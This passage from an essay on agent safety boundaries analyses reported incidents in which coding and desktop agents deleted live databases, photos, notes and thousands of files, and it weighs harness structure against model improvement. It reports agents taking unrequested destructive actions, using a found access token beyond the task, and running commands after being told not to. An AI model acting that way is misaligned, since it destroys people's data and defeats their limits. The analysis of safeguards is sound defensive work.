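| Task | Organise a desktop and delete temporary Office files | Routine work on a test system | Rebuild a test copy of a project | Renumber pages |
| Access | Shell commands on a family computer | A token that covered the whole hosting account | The developer's live files as well as the test copy | The professor's working files |
| Stated limit | Implied by the request | No destructive git commands unless the user asks | Leave the original files alone | Implied by the request |
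| Missing boundary | A block on deleting other files, or a holding folder | A narrower token and a delay before deletion | Read-only access to the live files | A block on deletion |
| Damage | About 15 years of photos | The live database | 48,218 files and the project's history | A syllabus and a year of lecture notes |
| Recovery | Through iCloud | From the host's own backups, within three days | Project history lost | Through Dropbox |
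| Response | The user warned others not to give agents their real files | The host added a 48-hour undo period | Other developers urged off-site backups | Not known |

Futurism also reports that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a business owner's company database in the summer of 2025. In another case it describes, a programmer complained that one of Google's agents wiped a hard drive when it should have cleared a cache.

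### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. Its founder, Crane, published a long account of the accident, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, replied with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both companies had reason to blame someone else, so the points on which they agree are the most credible.

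The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. While working on PocketOS's test system, the agent ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
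4. It sent a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions.
5. The API confirmed that the token was valid and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the live database.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive git commands, but the deletion was a request to Railway, which that rule didn't cover. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and that it had broken every principle it was given. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

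Accounts differ on how the agent got the credential. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent was allowed to operate with production-level access, which could suggest that someone granted it for the task. Crane and Railway both describe a token that the agent found on the user's machine. The token could delete live data, but nobody had supplied it for this work.

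The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be restricted to one environment, such as the test system. The token in the accident covered the whole account. Railway's description of its own product is probably right on this point, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

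Crane's complaint still has some merit. Those three kinds of token allow the same actions and differ only in where they work. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, a method of connecting outside applications. PocketOS presumably needed its token to manage its live service's domains. If so, even a token restricted to the live environment might have been able to delete the live database.

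Railway already had a boundary that would have prevented the immediate loss. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours and let the customer undo the deletion. Deletions through the API had no such delay, so the agent's command would have done the same damage if a person or a faulty script had sent it with the same token.

PocketOS could also have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, as Anthropic does with the vault in Managed Agents. A network allowlist would have been less useful if the agent needed Railway's API for its work on the test system, because the deletion request went to the same address.

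### How PocketOS got its data back

The backups Railway offered its customers seemed to have disappeared with the volume. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disasters such as a fire at a data centre. It used its own backups to recover the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the message in which Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that the API request had made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website. Railway has since added a delay before it deletes backups, and deletions through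 the API can now be undone for 48 hours, like those on the website.

This change would have turned the PocketOS accident into a short interruption, because Crane noticed it and contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less with a loss that nobody notices for weeks. If the shop's agent deleted last year's invoices in June, the shop might not find out until it prepared its tax return. An undo period protects the data only if the agent's own credential can't shorten it.

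Crane concludes more broadly that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that services such as Railway need to enforce the limits themselves. The accident supports this. A policy check in Cursor might have caught the request, but Railway's delay protects its customers whichever agent, script or person sends the deletion.

### The 48,000 deleted files

This accident is less certain because the published accounts rely on one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer available, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The Ukrainian site InternetUA gives the most detail, in *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026).

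The developer had asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock-option data. The agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, change and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 repairs went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror".

The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead somewhere else, in this case to the developer's live files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, the agent had written a clean-up script that treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them. The script deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were supposed to be deleted.

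The stated limit failed the same way the shop's 30-day rule did when the model misread a delivery date. The agent had an instruction not to touch the originals, but it did not recognise that the folders led to them. A policy check that read only the command might also have missed the problem, since deleting files in the mirror was part of the job.

The developer could have prevented the loss with either of two methods that existed long before AI agents. One was read-only access to the live files. The operating system checks permission to change a file at its real location, so it doesn't matter which link a program followed to get there. The other was to make the mirror from full copies instead of links, which would have used some extra disk space.

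A cap on deletions would have been harder to set, because the job legitimately needed to delete about 7,300 files. If the developer had approved 7,300 deletions in advance, the script could still have destroyed thousands of live files before reaching the cap, which would have been a serious loss, though smaller than 48,218.

A script did this damage, and a programmer with the same access who had never encountered junctions could have written it by hand. An agent makes such damage more likely because it can write and run a script in moments, before anyone has read it.

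The script destroyed most of the project's Git data, which was stored on the same computer and would normally have made it possible to restore old versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable and reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

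### The family photos and the law notes

The other two users recovered their data from services the agent had not affected. In February, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, Davidov said Cowork used terminal commands to delete a folder with about 15 years of family photos.

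Davidov tried Time Machine (Apple's backup software) and standard disk recovery, but neither worked. Apple support then pointed him to an iCloud feature that restores files deleted within the last 30 days, NDTV reports. Davidov advised others not to let Claude near anything that is "hard to repair".

As with Railway's API, the agent may have used a route that lacked a safeguard people normally have. People can recover a folder they drag to the Mac's Trash, but a standard delete command in the terminal bypasses the Trash, whoever runs it. A tool that moved files to a holding folder instead of deleting them would have let the agent finish the job and made the mistake easy to reverse.

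Cowork's mode without deletion, which Anthropic described in May, would also protect photos, but it would prevent the agent from deleting the temporary files as requested. The user could delete those by hand from a list the agent prepared. The few extra minutes of work seem reasonable for a folder that contains irreplaceable pictures.

In November, Claude deleted files belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine page-renumbering task. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the files included the autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

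Renumbering pages requires permission to change a document but not to delete it, so blocking deletion would not have interfered with the task. Version history also allows recovery from overwriting, which blocking deletion would not prevent. A person with the same access could have deleted the files just as easily, but probably not while trying to renumber pages.

In three of the four accidents, the data survived because there was a copy the agent couldn't reach. Apple, Dropbox and Railway had set up those copies to guard against ordinary mistakes and hardware failures, not agents. In the fourth, the script could reach the Git history, and the developer lost it. For a small company that can't foresee every bad command, a tested backup under a separate account may be the best boundary to set up first. A backup can't reverse a payment or retrieve a leaked file, so it doesn't replace limits on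 those actions.

### The television series that an agent may not have deleted

In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere (summarised in Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server.

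The broadcaster, TV4, denied that an agent was responsible (Priestley, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, 2026). It blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, 2026). The show needed a complete re-edit, and TV4 postponed it to 2027.

Without stronger evidence, this does not count as an agent accident. TV4 has an interest in how people see its production, but anonymous sources can also be wrong. If TV4 is right, the case is a useful comparison, because a person destroyed months of work without an agent. Either way, a working backup would have saved the season.

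### Why these accidents give no failure rate

Nobody knows how many agents had similar access and deleted nothing, or how many accidents went unreported. Suppose journalists report ten accidents in a year. If they hear about 1% of accidents and agents ran 10 million tasks, there were 1,000 accidents, or one per 10,000 tasks. If they hear about half and agents ran 100 million tasks, there were 20, or one per 5 million tasks. Ten reports are consistent with both rates, which differ by a factor of 500.

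Reported accidents also differ from typical ones. A founder, an investor and a law professor can all attract attention when something goes wrong, and a loss of valuable data is more likely to be reported than some files moved to the wrong folder. The cases here all involve deletion, partly because people notice missing files, whereas they might never notice that an agent had put wrong figures into a spreadsheet.

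Lists of earlier incidents have similar problems. Crane lists several involving Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. Crane also reports that a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which should limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. That would mean an existing boundary failed, which deserves investigation. But Crane compiled the list while arguing that Cursor was at fault, so it can't be used to estimate how often Cursor fails.

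Comparing these accidents directly with the systems that Pan and colleagues studied also wouldn't show that tight limits made the difference. Most of those systems were built for one job, whereas the agents in the accidents were general-purpose tools on somebody's computer. Errors in the surveyed systems are also less visible, since newspapers don't report it when a clinician corrects a faulty insurance form.

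In each of the four accidents, ordinary software that existed at the time could have prevented the deletion or made it reversible. The evidence is strongest in the PocketOS case, where Railway had already built such a safeguard for its website and later extended it to the API.

### Official guidance

Singapore's IMDA suggests human approval for large payments. Approval would also suit deletions that can't be undone, but Railway's API didn't require it before deleting PocketOS's database. Even if it had, a tired user might have accepted the request, and the token would still have covered the whole account. A company that follows guidance on human oversight therefore also needs to check which actions each of its suppliers' tokens allows, whether a deletion can be reversed, and whether the same token can delete the backups.

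## The objection that structure goes stale as models improve

Much of the software around an agent makes up for what an earlier model did badly. Suppose the shop spends three months writing code that makes its agent look up the order, classify the complaint and only then propose a refund. Then a new model comes out that does all this unprompted. The code still costs money to maintain, and it may stop the model from helping the customer who would rather have a toaster than another kettle. If this happens with every new model, a team that designs the structure first builds it around faults that will soon disappear.

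### The bitter lesson

The objection goes back to Sutton's (2019) essay about AI research in general, *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that over 70 years, general methods that take advantage of more computation had proved far more effective than any others. Researchers usually work as if the available computation were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge to get results sooner. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods can soon use much more of it. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent decades designing the features a program should look for in an image. Once networks that learned features directly from pixels had enough data and computation, they overtook these programs.

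Martin, who built an open-source agent that researches topics on the web, applied the lesson to agents in *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2025). He quotes Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, who recommends adding the structure that current computation and data require and removing it later, "because these shortcuts will bottleneck further improvement".

Martin's agent went through three versions:

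1. In late 2024, a model split each request into report sections. Other model calls researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and code joined them together. The system avoided tool calls because models did not yet make them reliably.
2. In 2025, after tool calling had improved, agents with tools planned the research themselves. Each agent still wrote its own section in parallel, and the sections still did not fit together well.
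3. Martin moved all the writing into one final step. This version scored 43.5 on a benchmark for research agents, which put it in the top ten.

Only the decision to avoid tool calls fits the objection well, because better models made it unnecessary. Writing in parallel was a poor choice that remained after a redesign, since it had produced disjointed reports from the start. Martin gives no scores for the earlier versions, so it is hard to tell how much either change helped.

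In The Light Cone's *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Cherny estimates that scaffolding might improve performance by 10–20%, but that the next model then wipes out the gain. A team can build the scaffolding and later rebuild it, or wait and get the improvement from the next model. Cherny works for a company that trains models, so he has a better idea than the shop does of what the next one will do.

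Anthropic describes a case of structure that went stale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its input approached the maximum length, so engineers added context resets to the harness, which restart the model with a shorter input. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this in the same harness, so the resets were no longer needed.

Lee (2026) takes the argument furthest in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*. He predicts that the next generation of models will make almost all harness code unnecessary, and he advises teams to treat it as something that lasts 90 days. His examples of such code include simplified versions of tools, separate planning steps, memory databases and teams of cooperating agents. For each part, he suggests asking what would happen if the model became much smarter next quarter, and how long the part would take to remove. He counts a part that would take a week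 to remove as debt.

### Smaller gains with stronger models

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether complex harnesses matter less for stronger models. It starts with public results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems reported in open-source software. The table shows the success rate with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and how many percentage points three advanced harnesses added to it.

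| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain from SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | Not reported |
| Gain from OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | Not reported |
| Gain from Tools | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

The gain from a better harness shrinks partly because stronger models leave fewer tasks unsolved. As a share of the tasks each model failed with the minimal harness, the gain from OpenHands still fell from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain from the Tools harness barely changed between those two models (22% and 21%) but was lower for Claude 4 Opus, at 17%.

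Hu and colleagues also ran their own comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full coding product, on 300 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. They tested both with five models from the Qwen family. OpenCode's lead fell from 6 points with the weakest model to 2.67 points with the strongest. That is a fall from 18 tasks to 8, so chance could explain much of it, although the lead narrowed fairly steadily from model to model.

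In the DeepSeek family, by contrast, OpenCode made little difference to the weakest model, helped the middle ones more, and hardly changed the result for the strongest (34.3% against 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't make good use of a complex harness, while strong models can solve many of the tasks without one.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found much the same in machine-learning engineering. Their agents had 24 hours to build a prediction program for each of 30 past public competitions. The researchers counted how often an agent's entry would have won a medal.

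Their own harness, Malena, runs one long session in which the model can read and write files and run commands. Malena prompts the model to continue whenever it stops and provides a few tools for submitting work, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. They compared Malena with four published harnesses, including MLEvolve, which searches a tree of candidate programs and calls the model to write each one.

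With the open model GLM 5.2, Malena won a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four published harnesses. None of the four clearly beat Malena with any of the strong models. With the smaller Gemma 4, MLEvolve was ahead on average, but that could be due to chance. Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their own harness more carefully than the others, though they fixed bugs in the others and tried different settings.

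Added complexity did not improve Malena either. On a subset of 14 tasks, it won medals 55.7% of the time, but the rate fell to 33.3% with three copies that could send each other messages.

A simple harness can cost more to run. With GLM 5.2, the simple harness Malena used about $12 of model computation per run because it resends an ever longer conversation, while a harness called AiScientist used about $2. Renting the hardware for 24 hours costs another $24 to $85, so the relative difference in the total bill is smaller.

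### Tasks where harnesses still help

Harder tasks can reverse the trend. In ProgramBench, an agent must write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode than with the minimal harness. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 with OpenCode and 52.3 with Claude Code.

Their explanation is that fixing a reported bug follows a fairly fixed routine, which developers may also have trained models to follow. Writing a large program leaves much more to organise. If people give better models harder work, a harness may therefore remain useful even though it no longer helps with earlier tasks.

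Hu and colleagues then added components to the minimal harness one at a time. With Qwen3.7-Max, tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points, and task-specific helper agents added 5.9. Compressing the conversation cut the input by 54% but lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed details the model needed later. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so these figures may not apply to ordinary use.

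In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked whether a model can learn to do what a harness does for it. Their theoretical result concerns finding a path through a network. Suppose a courier has 100 depots, and the shop wants to know whether a parcel can get from depot A to depot B. A harness can send the model simple questions, such as whether a van runs from C to D, and keep a list of the depots it has reached. It needs at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 questions.

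Without the harness, the model has to work out the answer from the whole map. Gai and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can't do this kind of path-finding for every map if the length of the reasoning it writes grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

They also tested the idea on competition mathematics with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. A harness that combined 85 model calls per problem reached 43.6%. When they trained the same model on records of those runs and had it answer in one pass, it levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, as did longer reasoning in a separate arithmetic experiment.

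This work gives some support to both sides. A harness can add abilities that a given model can't learn at its size, but a larger model, or one that reasons for longer, may not need that harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in their survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. They write that as developers train planning and checking into models, the harness remains, but the question becomes how much to leave in it.

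### Structure that helps and structure that limits

These experiments all measure how well agents complete tasks, not what damage the agents do along the way, and the researchers kept the main limits in place throughout. Hu and colleagues cut off network access in both coding benchmarks, capped the number of steps and the running time, and left permissions out of their analysis. Brilliantov and colleagues gave every harness the same hardware and 24-hour limit.

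The main reply to the objection is that structure does two jobs, and these studies measure only one. Some structure, such as a planning step or a context reset, makes the model more likely to succeed. Other structure, such as a refund cap, limits what the model can do. A model that plans well by itself no longer needs the planning step, but the cap is still useful whenever the model makes a mistake, even if that happens less often.

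Waiting for the next model is also riskier without a refund cap than without scaffolding. A team that goes six months without scaffolding gets somewhat worse results during that time, but a shop with no refund cap over the same period may lose money that no later model can recover.

The results from machine-learning engineering strengthen this reply. Brilliantov and colleagues measured the largest improvement when they let the model run commands and use files directly, instead of only replying with text. The same kind of access allowed an agent's script to delete 48,000 files. A simpler harness can need stricter limits because the model acts on the environment more directly.

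*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) found a similar division in the source code of eleven coding harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code, and its reported scores are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times larger, although the scores come from different models and dates. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. Codex combines coded rules, a model that reviews actions and an operating-system sandbox. The paper concludes that the large programs differ from the small one in areas such as safety, recovery and cost management, not in task completion.

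Changes to Claude Code also fit this pattern. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, two team members told Willison (2026) that they had cut the product's standing instructions by 80% for the newest models. Older models still get the full version. The team removed examples because the new models did better without them, along with many prohibitions, which could confuse a model when they conflicted with the user's request. The team kept paying outside testers to attack auto mode, which reviews the agent's actions.

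If a list of prohibitions makes a new model's ordinary work worse, a team that relies on stated limits has to choose between better work and keeping the limits. It can avoid the choice by enforcing the limits in code, where the model doesn't have to process them. Barbaste and colleagues saw some movement in this direction between April and July 2026, as developers moved rules about agents' behaviour from prompts into configuration settings.

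### The reply from ArbiterOS

Xu and colleagues, who designed ArbiterOS, generalize the reply. They distinguish a model's qualities from the guarantees of the runtime, the software in which the agent runs. A future model may write safe code almost every time, but its safety is still only probable, whereas a runtime guarantee has to hold whatever any single component does.

They give three examples. When an outside service fails, the runtime has to switch to a fallback plan. When an agent has a budget of $5, something has to stop it from spending more. When a bank has to prove that a check took place, it needs a record that nobody can alter. They conclude that "the governor must be separate from the governed", and compare a model that enforces its own rules to a lawyer who drafts a contract and then judges every dispute about it.

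The budget and the record are convincing examples. A counter that stops the agent at $5 works with any model, and a record proves little if the agent can rewrite it. The failed service is a weaker example, because a good model may find a better response than the programmer's fallback. But if the service running the model fails, code has to handle the failure, because the agent has no model to respond with.

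Parts of ArbiterOS could go stale too. Xu and colleagues want the runtime to manage what stays in the model's input, because models can lose or distort information. Context resets did a version of this job until one new model made them unnecessary. But the designers expect models to change, so they recommend adding a layer that keeps the agent's logic separate from any particular model, and retesting after each model change.

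Their argument shows that a model can't provide a guarantee, but not every job needs one. Xu and colleagues partly accept this, since they would base spending on reliability on what a failure would cost.

### Where the distinction is less clear

A fixed workflow often both guides the model and limits what it can do. The identity check at the start of Salesforce's refund workflow keeps a weak model on track and also prevents refunds to people who have not proved who they are. A team that removes the workflow because the new model no longer needs guidance would also remove the identity check.

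The team could first move the check into a precondition, so that code refuses every refund until the customer is verified. The model could then choose the sequence of the other steps, such as whether to ask for a photograph before or after looking up the order.

Limits can also become too tight as agents take on longer work. Nearly half of the systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues took fewer than five steps before a person intervened. In the best harness that Hu and colleagues built, Qwen3.7-Max took an average of 134 steps per ProgramBench task, so a five-step cap would rule out such work. A block on the fourth identical call helped a very small model, but an agent that supervises a 24-hour training run may have good reason to repeat the same progress check 50 times. Strict data-flow rules can hurt performance even more, as when FORGE's strictest version cut task success from 84% to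 33%.

Other limits work only if the model doesn't find a way around them. Anthropic moved credentials out of reach of generated code for this reason. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push" has the same weakness, because a better model may write the command another way. These limits go stale too, but the remedy is to strengthen them.

Lee argues that models are improving faster than the software built to contain them, so in the long run developers should rely less on outside limits and train good behaviour into the model. Even so, he wants live agents to have short lists of permitted tools, narrow credentials, approval for changes and a kill switch. This is hard to reconcile with the start of his article, where he counts lists of permitted tools as part of the harness code that he says will mostly disappear.

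His long-term argument also requires models to become more restrained as they become more capable. AISI found that newer Claude models overstepped less, but newer OpenAI models overstepped more. Some limits do not depend on outsmarting the model. For example, if the payment provider caps payouts at $500 a day, a cleverer refund request cannot raise the cap.

### Which boundaries survive a better model

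Whether a limit is still worth having depends on how much damage it prevents and how much useful work it blocks. The shop should keep its rule against refunding more than the price paid, even if a new model hardly ever breaks it, because the rule blocks almost no legitimate refunds.

Staff review is different because it costs money every time. When 2% of refunds were wrong, review was worthwhile for refunds above about $167. If a new model gets only 0.2% wrong, that threshold rises to about $1,667. The shop would then have good reason to stop reviewing most refunds, but only after measuring the new error rate on its own orders.

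The same reasoning suggests what to do with the other boundaries:

| Boundary or structure | With a better model |
|---|---|
| Refund rules based on the shop's own records | Keep |
| Daily cap on the payment account | Keep, and reconsider the amount if the agent handles more money |
| Credentials out of reach of generated code | Keep, since better models may find more uses for a stolen token |
| Backups under a separate account | Keep, since they also protect against staff mistakes and broken disks |
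| List of approved network addresses | Keep, and check again what each address allows |
| Rules that match the text of a command | Replace with limits in the operating system |
| Staff review above a set amount | Raise the amount if measured errors fall |
| Limits on steps and time | Raise for longer tasks, and keep a cap on spending |
| Block on repeated calls | Test whether the new model still needs it |
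| Fixed order of steps | Keep the preconditions for risky actions and test removing the rest |
| Planning steps, examples and context resets | Remove if tests show no benefit |

No experiment has tested this list as a whole. The entries about keeping limits are the safest, because keeping an unnecessary limit only adds some maintenance and blocks a few requests.

Each part of a program is easier to revise if it is separate from the others. Anthropic designed Managed Agents this way. Each session's log, the harness and the sandbox are separate components with simple, stable connections between them, so engineers can replace the harness without changing the sandbox. Anthropic compares this to an operating system's command for reading a file, which works the same way on a disk from the 1970s and on a modern drive.

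For the shop, this means keeping the refund cap out of the code that builds prompts and plans. A programmer who deletes an outdated planning step then has no reason to touch the cap. Martin advises builders to make structure easy to remove, which is good advice for structure that helps the model. The shop should be able to revise a limit easily, but the agent should not be able to remove it.

### An experiment that could decide the question

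An experiment that measures both task success and damage is still missing. Researchers could take tasks like those in AuthorizationBench, where an agent has a permitted route and a forbidden one, and run them on several models from the same family. They would start with every boundary on, then turn off one at a time. For each run, they would record whether the agent finished, what harm it did, how many legitimate actions the boundaries blocked and how much time people spent.

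Suppose turning off the refund cap led to losses of $5,000 per 1,000 tasks with a weak model and no losses with a strong one. The objection would then hold for that cap, at least for those tasks. If losses with the strong model were $4,000 instead, the cap would still be worth having, even if the model completed just as many tasks without it.

Turning off one boundary at a time can make each look less useful than it is. If the shop has a $50 limit per refund and a $100 limit per customer per day, either one contains much of the damage when the other is off. The researchers would also have to turn off combinations, but ten boundaries give 45 pairs, so they would probably test only the pairs most likely to overlap. Hu and colleagues found that the effects of helping components do not simply add up either.

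Rare accidents are the hardest to measure. If 3,000 runs produce no accident, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. At $100,000 per accident, that rate would mean an average loss of $100 per task, far more than most boundaries cost. Tests can therefore justify relaxing a limit on small, frequent errors much sooner than a limit on large, rare ones.

The Claude Code team has already used evidence to relax human code review. Its members told Willison that people used to review every change to the product's code. Over more than six months, the team replaced human review with automated review for groups of files where the automated reviewer was catching every issue. People still approve changes to the most critical code. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests for the automated reviewer.

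Once people stop reviewing those files, however, an error that the automated reviewer misses may go unnoticed until it causes an incident. Having people review a random sample of the files would catch some of these errors earlier. The shop could raise its review threshold from $50 to $80 for a month and have staff check a random sample of the refunds between $50 and $80 after they are paid. If the errors they find cost more than the reviews would have, the shop can go back to $50.
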